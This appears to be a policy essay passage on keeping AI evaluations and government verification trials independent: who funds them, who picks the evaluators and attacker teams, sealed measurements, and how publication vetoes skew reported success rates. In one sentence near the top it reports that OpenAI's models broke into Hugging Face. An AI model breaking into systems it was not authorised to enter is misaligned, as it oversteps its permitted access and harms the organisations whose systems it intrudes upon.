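An investigation can lack independence even when everyone is honest, because a company that funds it can end an awkward inquiry by declining to pay more. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the nonprofit METR investigated using credits that OpenAI paid for. The investigation used $400,000 worth of computing on AI models.

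The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Stan reports that California has also passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Neither would cover a trial between governments, but both would keep the company being evaluated from choosing its evaluator.

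Trial organizers can apply the same principle to the attackers. Each government should nominate a team, and the custodian should choose a third team with no stake in the result. The equipment's builder should have no say in choosing the teams. A host could reject a few individuals on security grounds, but an unlimited right to reject people would let it keep out the best attackers. American law has a useful rule for prizes, under which private donors may fund a federal competition but the agency may not give them special consideration in return.

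Each party should own what it brought, and the custodian should keep a sealed copy of the shared measurements so that neither side can alter or withhold them later. The hardest question is who may block publication. Suppose ten trials succeed and ten fail, and the builder, the host and the funder can each veto a report. If each independently blocks 30% of the failures and none of the successes, only about 34% (0.7³) of the failures become public, and readers will see a success rate of about 75% instead of 50%.

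Some details need protection, because a full description of a flaw would show others how to cheat. The custodian could publish the score and the number of serious flaws immediately, then give builders 90 days to fix the flaws before releasing the technical details. Governments could redact secrets unrelated to the equipment, but not the score. The fund should give the custodian the whole budget before testing starts, so no backer can end a trial that is going badly.
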